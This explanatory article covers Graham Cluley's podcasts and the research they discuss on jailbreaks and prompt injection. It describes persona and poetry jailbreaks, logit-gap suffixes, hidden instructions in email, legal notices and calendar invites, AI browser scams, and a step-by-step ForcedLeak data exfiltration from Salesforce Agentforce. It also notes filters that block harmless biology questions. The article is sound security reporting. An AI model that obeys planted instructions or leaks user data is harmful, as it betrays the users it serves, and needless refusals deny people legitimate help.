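# Graham Cluley on jailbreaks, prompt injection and the insecurity of AI systems

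## Who Graham Cluley is, and the attacks in question

Graham Cluley is a British computer-security specialist who has worked in the field since the early 1990s, first as an antivirus programmer and now as a speaker, writer and podcaster. His podcasts cover ransomware, fraud and attacks on AI systems. In a jailbreak, a user writes prompts that get a chatbot to break its maker's rules. In a prompt injection, somebody plants an instruction in material that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows it. Cluley has argued that AI systems are still far too easy to trick, and that businesses are adopting them faster than they can secure them.

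In A-Speakers' *Interview with Graham Cluley* (2017), Cluley recalled that nobody seemed sure whether viruses existed when he was studying computing, and that around 1990 he joined a mailing list where experts discussed the latest ones. Within a couple of years Dr Solomon's, an early antivirus company, had hired him as a programmer. He wrote the first version of its Anti-Virus Toolkit for Windows, according to his *About* page. He joined McAfee when it bought Dr Solomon's, then moved to Sophos. He was there from 1999 to 2013, according to a GSpeakers profile, *Graham Cluley*, as senior technology consultant, head of corporate communications and editor of the company's news site, Naked Security. He has therefore spent most of his working life explaining security rather than building it. The trade fair Infosecurity Europe inducted him into its Hall of Fame in 2011. He now works independently,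 giving talks to companies and writing for security vendors, including Bitdefender and Fortra.

He is good at condensing a security point into a joke. SANS, a security-training institute, credits him with "the cloud is just someone else's computer". Many of his jokes are at his own expense. In Smashing Security's *Replit panics, and the AI that will kill you* (2025), he described taking the company's virus-scanning engine home for an evening and bringing it back 20% faster but unable to detect any viruses, as he had none at home to test it on.

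### The two podcasts

Cluley launched Smashing Security, a weekly show about hacking, scams and privacy, in December 2016. Carole Theriault co-hosted it until the summer of 2025, and Cluley has since presented it with a changing guest. It has had more than ten million downloads. Cluley's site listed episode 494 on 26 November 2026. The show's blurb now advertises stories of "hacking, ransomware, cybersecurity, and rogue AI".

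While Cluley was on it, The AI Fix was a comic round-up of AI news, which he presented with Mark Stockley. Stockley is cybersecurity evangelist at ThreatDown, the business arm of the antivirus company Malwarebytes. My Podcast Data's catalogue of The AI Fix dates the first episode to 15 April 2024. In that fourteen-minute episode, Cluley tried to convince Stockley that AI does not exist. Three more episodes followed at irregular intervals before Cluley announced the show in late June in *Introducing… The AI Fix podcast*, calling it a "humorous look" at the technology. The show then became weekly. The hosts swapped odd news items, regularly including some about robot dogs, before each told the other one longer story.

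Attacks on AI systems made up a small part of *The AI Fix*, and Cluley did not tell all of those stories, so a claim made on the show is not necessarily his. Cluley and Stockley's episode notes credit Stockley with the stories about jailbreaks in verse, orders written in invisible characters, and DAN, an early jailbreak persona for ChatGPT. Cluley's stories include one about using fiction to coax malware out of ChatGPT and another about whether anyone should trust an AI-powered browser with a password.

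His last episode was number 85, published on 27 January 2026. A week later, the notes to number 86 in Audible's listing of The AI Fix (2026) listed only Stockley, with David Ruiz as guest host, and didn't explain the change. By March the show's description referred to "tech veteran Mark Stockley and his guests", and Stockley was still the sole presenter when the hundredth episode came out in May. Cluley continued to cover the subject on Smashing Security, for instance in *This AI security flaw might be impossible to fix* (2026), with Tanya Janca as his guest.

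Smashing Security publishes full transcripts, each with a warning at the top that software generated it and nobody checked it. They contain obvious errors. The transcript of "Replit panics", for example, opens with "Rip Cord Panics" and runs Cluley's and Stockley's lines together under Cluley's name. For The AI Fix, Cluley's site has a one-paragraph description of each episode. These descriptions are good evidence of what Cluley chose to talk about and when, but weak evidence of what he concluded.

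On both shows Cluley is a practitioner retelling other people's research to a general audience, so the numbers he cites are only as reliable as the original studies. He contributes his choice of stories and the judgement of someone who has watched software fail for three decades. That judgement can be hard to read because he jokes, and what he says is not always his position, as when he opened a series by arguing that AI does not exist. He does not dismiss the technology. In September 2025, in *How hackers turned AI into their new henchman*, he told Stockley that he had used AI to explain and improve code he wrote many years ago, and that he found the results "very impressive".

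Companies that sell security or IT products sponsor Smashing Security. The sponsors of one February 2026 episode included Meter (network equipment), Vanta (compliance software) and Passwork (password management). The password manager Proton Pass sponsored another episode, which included an interview with Son Nguyen Kim of Proton Pass about the hidden risks of AI agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is listed as a sponsor of The AI Fix beneath the notes to episodes 82 to 89 in Audible's British listing. The same notes on Audible's Indian site and on Apple Podcasts lack that line, so the British listing doesn't establish when the sponsorship began or which episodes Anthropic paid for.

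### One stream of text

A large language model, or model, is a program that is trained on text and replies by predicting what comes next. It is the core of a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The attacks Cluley describes depend on how such a program receives its input, which a harmless example can show.

Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant to summarise a supplier's message about a late delivery. Below the signature, the sender has added a sentence in white letters on a white background, invisible to the worker, asking any AI that reads the email to end its summary with a pancake recipe. The assistant's software combines the developer's standing instructions (be brief, be polite), the worker's request and the text of the email, in that order, into a single sequence for the model. This includes the white sentence, because its colour does not remove it from the text. The model predicts a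 fitting continuation, and since its training has rewarded it for following instructions like this one, the summary may well end with a pancake recipe.

The email carried no attachment or malicious program, and the sender never touched the worker's computer. Stockley compared this sort of trick to the traps some teachers set for pupils who paste their homework into ChatGPT. The teachers add an instruction in white text to use the word "Frankenstein", and the essay comes back full of it. Cluley likened the model to an "obedient Labrador".

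Developers put markers around each part of the input to tell the model where it came from, and they train the model to give the developer's and the user's words more weight than words found in a document. But the markers are part of the same sequence as the text, and the extra weight is a learned tendency. TWiT's *Can AI Ever Be Secure*, a summary of an episode of the podcast Security Now, explains that the network keeps no separate channels for different sources, so outside text that merely sounds like a user's command may get treated as one. This is called role confusion.

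Bruce Schneier, a veteran security writer, traced the problem back to the telephone network in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). In the 1960s a caller could get free calls from an AT&T pay phone by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into it, and a toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce the right note. The trick worked because the commands that controlled the switch travelled along the same line as the callers' voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not close the hole until a new signalling system, which became standard in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel that callers' tones could not reach.

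Schneier argues that nobody knows how to make the same repair to a language model. A telephone switch doesn't need to interpret the conversation it carries, but a model can't summarize an email unless the email's content affects its output. Schneier describes models as modifying themselves in response to input, which is imprecise, because reading an email changes only the text from which the model predicts, not the trained network. His argument still holds, because the developer wants the email to influence the answer in one way but not in another, and both influences arrive through the same input.

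Attacks can do more harm when the model is part of an AI agent, which connects it to tools so that it can send messages, buy things, run code or delete files as well as answer questions. The model still only produces text, but some of that text is commands, which the surrounding software executes. The software then adds the results to the text the model reads before its next step. Cluley's example in August 2025 was a coding agent from the company Replit that had permission to read, write and run code. An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages and act on them for its user.

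If the email assistant has such tools, an attacker could use the white sentence to request last month's invoices be sent to a stranger's address, instead of requesting pancakes. Moving private data out of a system to an attacker is called data exfiltration. Least privilege, an old security rule, limits the damage by giving each person or program only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises mail needs to read mail but not send it.

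### Who attacks whom

A guardrail is any training, filter or rule meant to stop a model from producing or doing something its maker forbids. Training makes the model itself likely to refuse, while a filter is separate software that inspects what goes in or comes out. Cluley and Stockley's favourite example was that ChatGPT, for a time, returned an error message when a user asked about somebody named David Mayer. Cluley guessed that OpenAI's lawyers had asked for the block. Such an abrupt error looks more like a filter than something the model had learned.

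A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its maker's safety rules. The user who enters it is the attacker. If the model explains how to make a weapon, the possible victims are members of the public outside the conversation.

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions in text it was given as data. According to an Economist article quoted in Simon Willison's *Why AI systems might never be secure*, Willison, a programmer, and others coined the term independently in the summer of 2022. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in an email, web page, form or file that the model later reads for its user, as in the pancake case. The user has done nothing wrong but is usually the one harmed, because their own assistant follows the attacker's instructions.

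Direct prompt injection is closer to jailbreaking. In both, the attacker is the person typing, but direct prompt injection targets the instructions a business has given its chatbot, which may have little to do with safety. Schneier mentions a customer who got a car dealership's bot to sell a car for a dollar. In January 2024 the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service bot after customers found that it would swear on request. The DPD case could be called either a jailbreak or a direct prompt injection, and the choice matters little, since in both the user is working against the company that runs the bot.

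The distinction between indirect injection and jailbreaks matters because guardrails against jailbreaks mostly look for forbidden content, and a planted instruction often contains none. An honest user might type "Forward this message to the following address" on any working day, but the same sentence is an attack when an attacker writes it. In a RedMonk interview about prompt injection, Willison described a common mistake of confusing moderation, which keeps a model from saying bad things, with security, which keeps an attacker from making it leak private data or misuse its tools.

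Cluley's shows sometimes conflate jailbreaks and prompt injection. The September 2025 episode of Smashing Security opens with instructions hidden in an email, which is an indirect injection. Cluley then introduces guardrails as the defence, says that they exist to stop an attack that "jailbreaks the system", and illustrates their weakness with a trick involving run-on sentences, which is a jailbreak. His main story, about instructions hidden in the legal small print of computer code, follows as "another example" of an attack hidden in data. The researchers at the security firm Pangea who devised that attack used the term "prompt injections" in the title of their report. At one point he lists stealing credit card details and supplying a recipe for a biological weapon as things a jailbroken AI might do, although the theft would harm the person using the assistant, while the recipe would help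 that person and endanger everyone else.

He shares this loose usage with respected figures such as Schneier, whose definition, a prompt that tricks a model "into doing something it shouldn't", would cover every case above. The attacks also exploit the same readiness to follow whatever instructions the text contains. The loose usage does no harm to a listener who wants to know whether chatbots are easily tricked, but it can mislead one who is about to connect an assistant to the company mailbox, because a chatbot's record of refusing dangerous questions is poor evidence of how it will treat an order buried in a supplier's email.

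## Jailbreaks: how easily chatbots are talked out of their rules

Cluley thinks that guardrails are real but too easy to get round. In episode 433 of Smashing Security, from September 2025, he called AI models "partially house-trained", because their makers have taught them to refuse some requests. Later in the same story, reacting to LegalPwn, a prompt injection in legal small print, he marvelled that companies had spent billions of dollars on a technology that was "so easy to dupe". He then named three models that had resisted the attack well. He gave no figure with either remark for how often guardrails fail. Some of the research behind the jailbreaks on his shows does include figures, which differ enormously between models.

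### Personas and invented worlds

In *The AI Fix #2*, an episode from 20 May 2024, Stockley introduced Cluley to DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which Cluley described as ChatGPT's "evil alter-ego". The user asks ChatGPT to play a character who has no rules, then puts the forbidden question to the character. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that this kind of role-play makes it unclear whether the model's rules still apply.

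The show notes also linked to three papers on more technical attacks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Zou and colleagues, described a program that adds a string of near-gibberish to a forbidden request. The program changes the string one piece at a time and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to agree. AutoDAN looks for readable strings, and ArtPrompt spells out words as pictures made of keyboard characters.

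This evidence is dated, since DAN and the three papers concern the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024. By mid-2025 the gibberish strings were transferring badly from one model to another. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, found such strings on small models and then tried them on larger ones from the same families. The strings worked on 59% of harmful requests to a large Llama model from Meta, but on fewer than 5% to a large Qwen model from Alibaba. Random characters worked about as well as the strings on both models.

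Cluley told the story in episode 44 of *The AI Fix*, in April 2025, promising to explain how ChatGPT's "love for Young Adult fiction" could turn it into a malware developer. In the same episode, ChatGPT declined to help build a crystal meth lab. Cluley's links for the episode include a report on research by the network-security company Cato Networks.

Cato Networks' *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor* (2025) describes how Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the company, invented a detailed fictional world in which writing malware was normal work. He gave each chatbot a role in it, with tasks and challenges. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek all then wrote programs that steal login details from the Chrome browser.

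Cato concluded that people with no expertise could now create malware. Simonovich had never written any, but a professional threat researcher knows what malware has to do and can tell whether it works. Cato's announcement gives no success rate and no comparison with what a beginner could do without a chatbot. It is good evidence that the guardrails of three popular products failed in early 2025, but much weaker evidence of what amateur criminals can do.

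### The sentence without a full stop

In episode 433, Cluley told listeners that "Palo Alto Research" had found a simple way through the guardrails by using terrible grammar and never reaching a full stop. He demonstrated by repeating "and on" until he begged Stockley to interrupt him. The finding came from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Research group discovers method to circumvent artificial intelligence censorships* credits Unit 42 with the advice "Never let the sentence end", which comes from Li and Liu's paper.

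The paper is about something more general than punctuation. Before a model produces a word, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Safety training raises the scores of words that open a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", above those of words that open a helpful answer. Li and Liu call the difference the refusal–affirmation gap:

gap = score of refusing − score of agreeing

A model that refuses a harmful request can still produce the helpful answer, but is less likely to. Li and Liu wrote a program that estimates how much each possible word, when added to the end of the request, would shrink the gap in likelihood between the refusal and the helpful answer. It ranks the words and adds the best ones until their combined effect should close the gap. This takes fewer than 20,000 evaluations of a small model, compared with about 4.1 million for the older gibberish method.

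They tested the resulting endings on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with one attempt at each of 500 harmful requests. Depending on the model, between 46% and 100% of the replies contained no refusal, and between 38% and 95% both contained no refusal and stayed on the subject. A language model marked the replies but did not check whether the advice would work. Unit 42's *Logit-Gap Steering* later reported a success rate above 75% on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released after the paper came out.

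Li and Liu noticed that the pull towards refusing grew sharply just after a sentence ended and weakened again in the middle of the next one. They measured this with a stand-in because they had no access to the scoring systems that companies use in training. Cluley's explanation, that a full stop gives the guardrail a chance to act, is close to the paper's own wording, but his demonstration is misleading. The attack's endings are short, typically ten word-pieces or fewer on one mid-sized Qwen model, and several of the paper's examples contain full stops or exclamation marks. Billy Hewlett, who runs AI research at Palo Alto Networks, said that the attack had more to do with the basic workings of the model than with good or bad grammar. Typing a rambling request into ChatGPT would not reproduce it, and Li and Liu did not test ChatGPT or any other closed model.

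### Poetry

Stockley presented the best-known of these jailbreaks in December 2025. Cluley credits him in *The AI Fix #79* with discovering that poetry "could be a universal jailbreak", but Bisconti and colleagues did the research at Sapienza University of Rome and Icaro Lab, part of the AI-ethics company DEXAI.

Researchers wrote 20 poems in English and Italian that each expressed a dangerous request through imagery and ended with an explicit instruction. They sent each poem once to 25 models from nine developers. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all 20 poems, while OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano gave none.

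To find out whether this depended on their skill as poets, Bisconti and colleagues also took 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety test and had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn them into verse. They compared the replies to the original and verse versions.

| Developer | Unsafe replies to prose | Unsafe replies to verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
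| Qwen | 6% | 62% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |
| All models | 8% | 43% |

"Universal" is too strong, because verse had a large effect on most developers' models but a small one on OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe replies to verse than to prose. The headline claim of success rates "up to 18 times higher" is based on one model, Qwen3 Max.

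The show notes linked to both the paper and a critique of it by David Gerard, who writes the blog Pivot to AI. The critique's title, as it appears under Stockley's story, calls the paper "chatbot-made marketing 'science'". According to commenters on Schneier's post *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, Gerard described the paper as an advert in the shape of a paper and asked why its authors had relied on chatbots. One commenter replied that automatic conversion was the point, since it showed how little effort the attack takes.

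That answers the objection to using a machine to write the poems, but not the objection to how the replies were marked. Three models judged whether each reply was unsafe, and all three were also among the 25 being tested. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the verse. The authors acknowledge that such judges tend to call too many replies unsafe, yet they describe their own rates as a probable lower bound. People also labelled 600 of the replies, and the authors report strong agreement between these labels and the judges' verdicts. The paper also contains careless errors. For example, the text gives the Claude models' failure rate on the 20 poems as 45–55%, but the table gives it as 10–45%. These faults make the exact percentages doubtful, but they don't easily explain a jump from 8% to 43% under the same judges.

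Schneier objected instead that the authors had withheld the poems on security grounds. He thought they should release their data. Without the poems, outsiders cannot repeat the first experiment. He later added a link to a rebuttal of the paper.

### Why a change of form works

Developers train a model on an enormous range of writing, including novels, plays and verse. They then train it to refuse harmful requests, using a far narrower set of examples. The model can therefore understand a request in a style that hardly appears in its safety training. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a sequel to the poetry study, explains in this way why jailbreaks written in verse succeed. Researchers call the problem mismatched generalization, because the model's ability to understand extends further than its tendency to refuse.

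A second weakness, competing objectives, better fits both DAN and Cato's fictional world. The developer has trained the model to follow instructions and stay in character, but also to refuse some requests. The attacker sets up a scene in which refusing would mean disobeying instructions or breaking character. According to the sequel, the two weaknesses usually operate together.

Researchers at Northeastern University, MIT and Meta found a harmless case of the same reliance on form, according to IT Brew's *Who needs tech?* (2025). They asked models "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the grammar of one about where a city is, and the models answered "France". The researchers recommended training on more varied sentence structures, partly because attackers might exploit this reliance to get round refusals.

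*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) examined what happens inside models as they process such prompts, and found that they do register that they are reading a poem. Removing any one poetic device did not reliably stop the attack, and no single device was enough to make it work. Irregularities of form seem to add up until the model fails to detect harmful content. Training a model to refuse rhyming requests would therefore stop only some of these attacks. Federico Pierucci, who co-wrote the poetry paper, told DW that his team had perhaps found "just one" of several forms of expression that work this way.

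### Jailbreaks in 2026

The strongest evidence that guardrails have improved comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models with their makers' cooperation. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which are much harder to achieve than getting a chatbot to say one offensive thing. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a member of the institute, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently produces accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges a real project would need.

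AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly says it rose from minutes to several hours. AISI saw such gains only for certain models and kinds of harmful request, so they do not show that chatbots in general have become hard to fool. Automation could also reduce the expert time needed again. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

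Much of the added protection is outside the model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters called classifiers, which look for dangerous uses. When they detect a request about hacking, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. This addresses the weakness Unit 42 had pointed out, since an attacker who gets the main model to agree still has to get past the classifiers.

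SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. According to Anthropic, as relayed by XOOMAR on the developer site DEV Community, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug-bounty programme before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1.

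A less reassuring independent test, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), ran four families of automated attack against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three other models rechecked every apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most of the attacks, but the study concluded that the remaining weakness was larger than overall averages suggest. Low averages can be deceptive because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

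Jailbreaks have therefore become harder on the best-defended models, especially for biology and hacking. It is unknown whether they have become rarer, because these tests measure what skilled attackers can do, not how often ordinary users succeed. "So easy to dupe" fairly described many models when Cluley said it, but it no longer fits the most closely guarded uses of the strongest ones. It may still fit open-weight models, which users can run without the maker's filters.

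The stronger filters also hinder honest users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to the weaker model. Anthropic reduced these false alarms in Fable 5.1 but chose to keep blocking some harmless requests while it worked to make the classifiers more accurate.

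## Prompt injection and data leakage in assistants and agents

Cluley's examples of indirect prompt injection in 2025 range from email summaries that mislead their readers to agents that open a window or send customer records to a stranger.

### Assistants that mislead their users

Cluley began his story in episode 433 with an email containing invisible text. If the recipient asked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to summarize it, the hidden text could make Gemini direct them to a phishing site, a fake page that collects passwords.

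Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, describes the original demonstration, which a researcher submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for reporting flaws in AI systems. Gemini ended its summary with a warning, apparently from Google, that somebody had the user's password, and gave a number to call. The hidden text was inside a tag that made it look like an administrator's order, which Figueroa thinks is why Gemini gave it priority. This version directed users to a phone number rather than a website. However, Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* reports a test in which a journalist got Gemini to include links to active phishing sites, so Cluley's description was fair.

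People who distrust a stranger's email may still trust a notice in Google's own summary. But Figueroa rated the risk as moderate, because victims lose nothing unless they call the number or click the link. Google said it had no indication of anyone using the trick, according to SC Media. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that Google had updated its models to recognise such instructions. Google had already published defences after similar attacks in 2024, but the technique still worked in July 2025. One remedy Figueroa proposed, which doesn't depend on the model, is for Google to strip out invisible text before Gemini receives the email.

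That remedy would do nothing against LegalPwn, Cluley's main story in the same episode, because the attack puts its instructions in plain sight, in legal notices that few people read. Pangea's *Abusing Legal Disclaimers to Trigger Prompt Injections* describes a test in which researchers asked 12 models to review a program containing a reverse shell, which connects a victim's computer to an attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on it. The researchers added a comment, which a computer skips when it runs the program but a model reads, telling the reviewer to ignore the dangerous part and call the code safe.

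With only that instruction, all 12 models flagged the code as malicious. When the researchers put the same instruction inside a fake copyright warning, licence restriction or similar notice, several models called the code safe. Cluley left out this comparison, although it is the most informative part of the study. The models that called the code safe did so only when the instruction had legal wording around it. This doesn't fit his picture of an obedient Labrador, which suggests a model that follows any order it comes across.

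The success of the attacks also depended on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Telling the models to warn users about security problems had mixed results. Some models did worse because they described what the code appeared to do and left out the dangerous function. A stronger system prompt, which put safety above anything the user might ask, stopped all but one attack. Pangea then wrote a more elaborate injection, telling the model to dismiss the code as routine maintenance and offer instructions for making a tinfoil hat. GPT-4o complied even with the stronger system prompt. Cluley described the tinfoil-hat attack but didn't mention how well the stronger prompt had worked against simpler attacks.

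Most of the 12 models failed at least once. TechTalks' *New prompt injection attack weaponizes fine print to bypass safety* (2025) lists the four that resisted every attempt: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, Microsoft's Phi 4 and Meta's Llama Guard 4. Cluley praised the same models apart from Sonnet 4. Llama Guard is an odd comparison because Meta built it to label content as safe or unsafe, not to hold conversations. All 12 date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results are little help in deciding which of today's models to trust. Pangea also had a commercial interest in reporting that its own filter, AI Guard, caught every injection, and it did not report how often the filter raises false alarms.

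The attack also worked on finished products. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant for programmers, called Pangea's test project safe and recommended running the reverse shell. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, mistook the malicious file for a simple calculator. Pangea prepared the files for these tests, and its report names no victims.

Cluley compared this to an antivirus product cheerfully inviting its user to install a Trojan horse. He concluded that listeners "may be wise not to trust the verdict" of an AI on whether code is safe. In the same story he called AI systems "pretty damn good" at finding bugs. The two remarks are compatible because a reviewer that catches honest mistakes can still miss malicious code if the person who wrote it added comments to mislead the reviewer. Such comments are most likely in code from strangers, which is also the code people most need checked.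 An AI's warning about code therefore deserves more trust than its assurance that the code is safe.

### The calendar invitation

A few weeks earlier, in *Poisoned Calendar invites, ChatGPT, and Bromide*, Cluley had told his guest Dave Bittner how a calendar invitation could turn on somebody's boiler. The research came from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 attacks on assistants that use Gemini, most of them delivered by an invitation or an email.

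To open a window, the attacker sends the victim a meeting invitation with an instruction in its title. The victim later asks Gemini about the week's meetings, and Gemini fetches the titles, including the planted one. Following the instruction, Gemini waits until the victim says something like "thanks", then opens the window through Google Home, the app that controls household devices.

Cluley said that the delay got past Gemini's safety filters, and guessed that the researchers also wanted to make the link with the invitation less obvious. The paper gives a more specific reason. Gemini divides its work among specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the home, under a coordinating model. Google did not let the calendar agent call the home agent, but the calendar agent passes its results to the coordinator, which can call any of the others. The planted text reached the coordinator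 in the list of meetings, and the coordinator acted on it when the user next spoke.

Cluley compared the attack to SQL injection, in which somebody types a database command into a website's search box and a badly built site runs it. The comparison explains the confusion well, but programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, and language models have no equivalent separation.

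Nassi and colleagues ran all their experiments on their own accounts. They got Gemini to delete appointments, stream the user over Zoom and open a web page that revealed roughly where the user was. They also leaked the titles of six meetings by having Gemini open a web address with the titles added to the end. Cluley said that Gemini could be tricked into grabbing "your actual emails", but the email theft described in the paper captured a subject line. Nassi and colleagues' count of 14 attacks is also slightly generous, because they rely on an earlier researcher's demonstration for disinformation and infer from the email theft that a self-spreading worm would work, without describing one that spread.

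The researchers rated ten of the 14 threats as high risk or worse, partly because an attacker needed only a laptop and the victim's email address. The invitation also has to reach the victim's calendar. Google lets users block invitations from unknown senders, but the researchers expected most people to keep the more permissive default.

Cluley said that the theft of emails and other information scared him more than the attacks on smart homes. This was sensible, since far more people have email than have smart home devices that Gemini can control. He doubted that users could turn off Gemini's access to their email, but Nassi and colleagues recommend disabling every agent a user doesn't need, which suggests that people had at least some choice.

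In an interview described in Cluley's *AI gets hacked, and BitLocker gets bypassed*, Son Nguyen Kim of Proton Pass compared connecting an agent to email and calendar with hiring someone and handing over every key without a background check. The comparison fits these attacks better on access than on vetting, because Gemini had no bad intentions for a check to uncover. It followed instructions in a stranger's invitation, and with less access it could have done less in response.

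The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Google began asking users to confirm sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and added classifiers to detect planted instructions. It then reran the researchers' prompts, with many variations, to test the new defences. Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in a statement, although the researchers had filmed Gemini operating a real boiler and real windows.

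Bittner asked whether Google had fixed the problem or only "air quote fixed" it, and Cluley replied that it was "hard to tell". He was a little worried that Google was using AI to fight problems in its own AI. The confirmation step partly addresses this worry, because ordinary software can require the user's approval regardless of what the model has read, but it protects only users who read the request before approving it. Nassi and colleagues estimated that a full set of defences would reduce every risk to medium or below, but they based this on rescoring the attacks, not on testing a repaired system. The University of Hong Kong's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* describes a separate flaw, in which an invitation bypassed Google Calendar's privacy controls and exposed details of private meetings.

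### AI browsers and old scams

An AI browser can reach any website, so it is exposed to ordinary fraud as well as planted instructions. In 2025, Guardio's *Scamlexity* tested Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, on three scams.

The first was a fake Walmart shop, which the researchers built with a single prompt to an AI website builder. With the shop already open, they told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs it found the watch, put it in the basket and entered the saved address and card details without asking for confirmation. In others it refused, or asked the user to complete the purchase. Guardio does not say how many runs ended each way, so its test shows that Comet could give card details to a fraudster, but not how often.

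For the second scam, the researchers posed as an investment manager at Wells Fargo, an American bank, and sent an email from a new ProtonMail address. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Comet marked the email as a task, followed the link, invited the user to log in and helped fill in the form. The user never had to look at the sender's address or choose to click the link, and so lost two chances to notice the fraud.

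Only the third test used prompt injection. A message from a supposed doctor's office linked to a page with a captcha, a check meant to keep out automated visitors. Invisible text described this one as a special captcha that an AI could solve by clicking a button. Comet clicked the button, which downloaded a file. The researchers had made the file harmless, but a criminal could have used malware.

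Perfectly separating instructions from data would stop the fake captcha but not the other two scams. In the shop scam, Comet followed its user's instruction and failed to notice that the seller was a fraud. The user had also been partly fooled, because they were already at the fake shop when they asked Comet to buy something. Guardio, which sells protection against scams, recommends giving AI browsers the checks that already protect people, such as phishing detection and warnings about imitation web addresses. Google's Safe Browsing service was active in Comet during the tests but had not flagged the shop or the bank page.

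Cluley discussed gullible browsing agents in episode 67 of The AI Fix, *Will Smith's AI crowd scandal, and gullible agents fall for scams*. The episode description calls them "click-happy as your most credulous distant relative". Seven episodes later, according to the notes to *AGI, LLM brain rot, and how to scam an AI browser*, he wondered whether anyone should trust an AI browser with passwords, a credit card "or, frankly, anything at all". Guardio's test supports his concern about credit cards, because Comet took the payment details from the browser's saved information. A user who had saved no card would have had to enter one by hand, with another chance to look at the shop. His joke about trusting it with nothing goes further than the evidence, since a browser that isn't logged in to any account can still do useful research at little risk.

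### ForcedLeak, step by step

Cluley explained a data leak in most detail in Smashing Security's *Salesforce's trusted domain of doom* (2025), an episode from 2 October. Salesforce sells the most widely used customer relationship management system, a database of a company's customers and sales prospects. Its Agentforce platform lets businesses build AI agents that work with this data. Many businesses also use a Salesforce feature called Web-to-Lead, an online form that adds anyone who fills it in to the database as a "lead", or possible customer. The security company Noma found a way to use the form to steal data, and named it ForcedLeak. It works as follows:

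1. The attacker fills in the form and writes instructions in the box marked "Description". The box accepts up to 42,000 characters, or 7,000 to 8,000 words by Cluley's estimate.
2. An employee asks Agentforce to look at the new lead and answer its questions. This is a normal request, and the employee does nothing wrong.
3. Agentforce fetches the lead and follows the planted instructions along with the employee's. They start with harmless questions, such as how many leads the company has and what colour red and yellow make. Cluley explained that the colour question tested whether the agent would answer queries outside its intended job.
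4. The instructions then ask for the leads' email addresses. Agentforce looks them up and joins them into one long string of text.
5. The last instruction asks Agentforce to end its reply with an image from the attacker's server, and to include the string in the image's web address. When the employee's browser tries to display the image, it sends the whole address to the server, which now has the email addresses.

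The request for the image carries the data out, so the attack works even if the employee never clicks on the image or notices it.

Salesforce had anticipated this kind of leak and used a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load material. But the list still included a domain that Salesforce had allowed to expire. Noma bought it for $5, and the employee's browser then sent the data to Noma's server because the domain was still on the list.

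ForcedLeak scored 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry's standard measure of severity. Cluley described that score as "one step shy of everything's on fire and the sprinklers are broken". Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the flaw was first rated 9.1. It affected only organisations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

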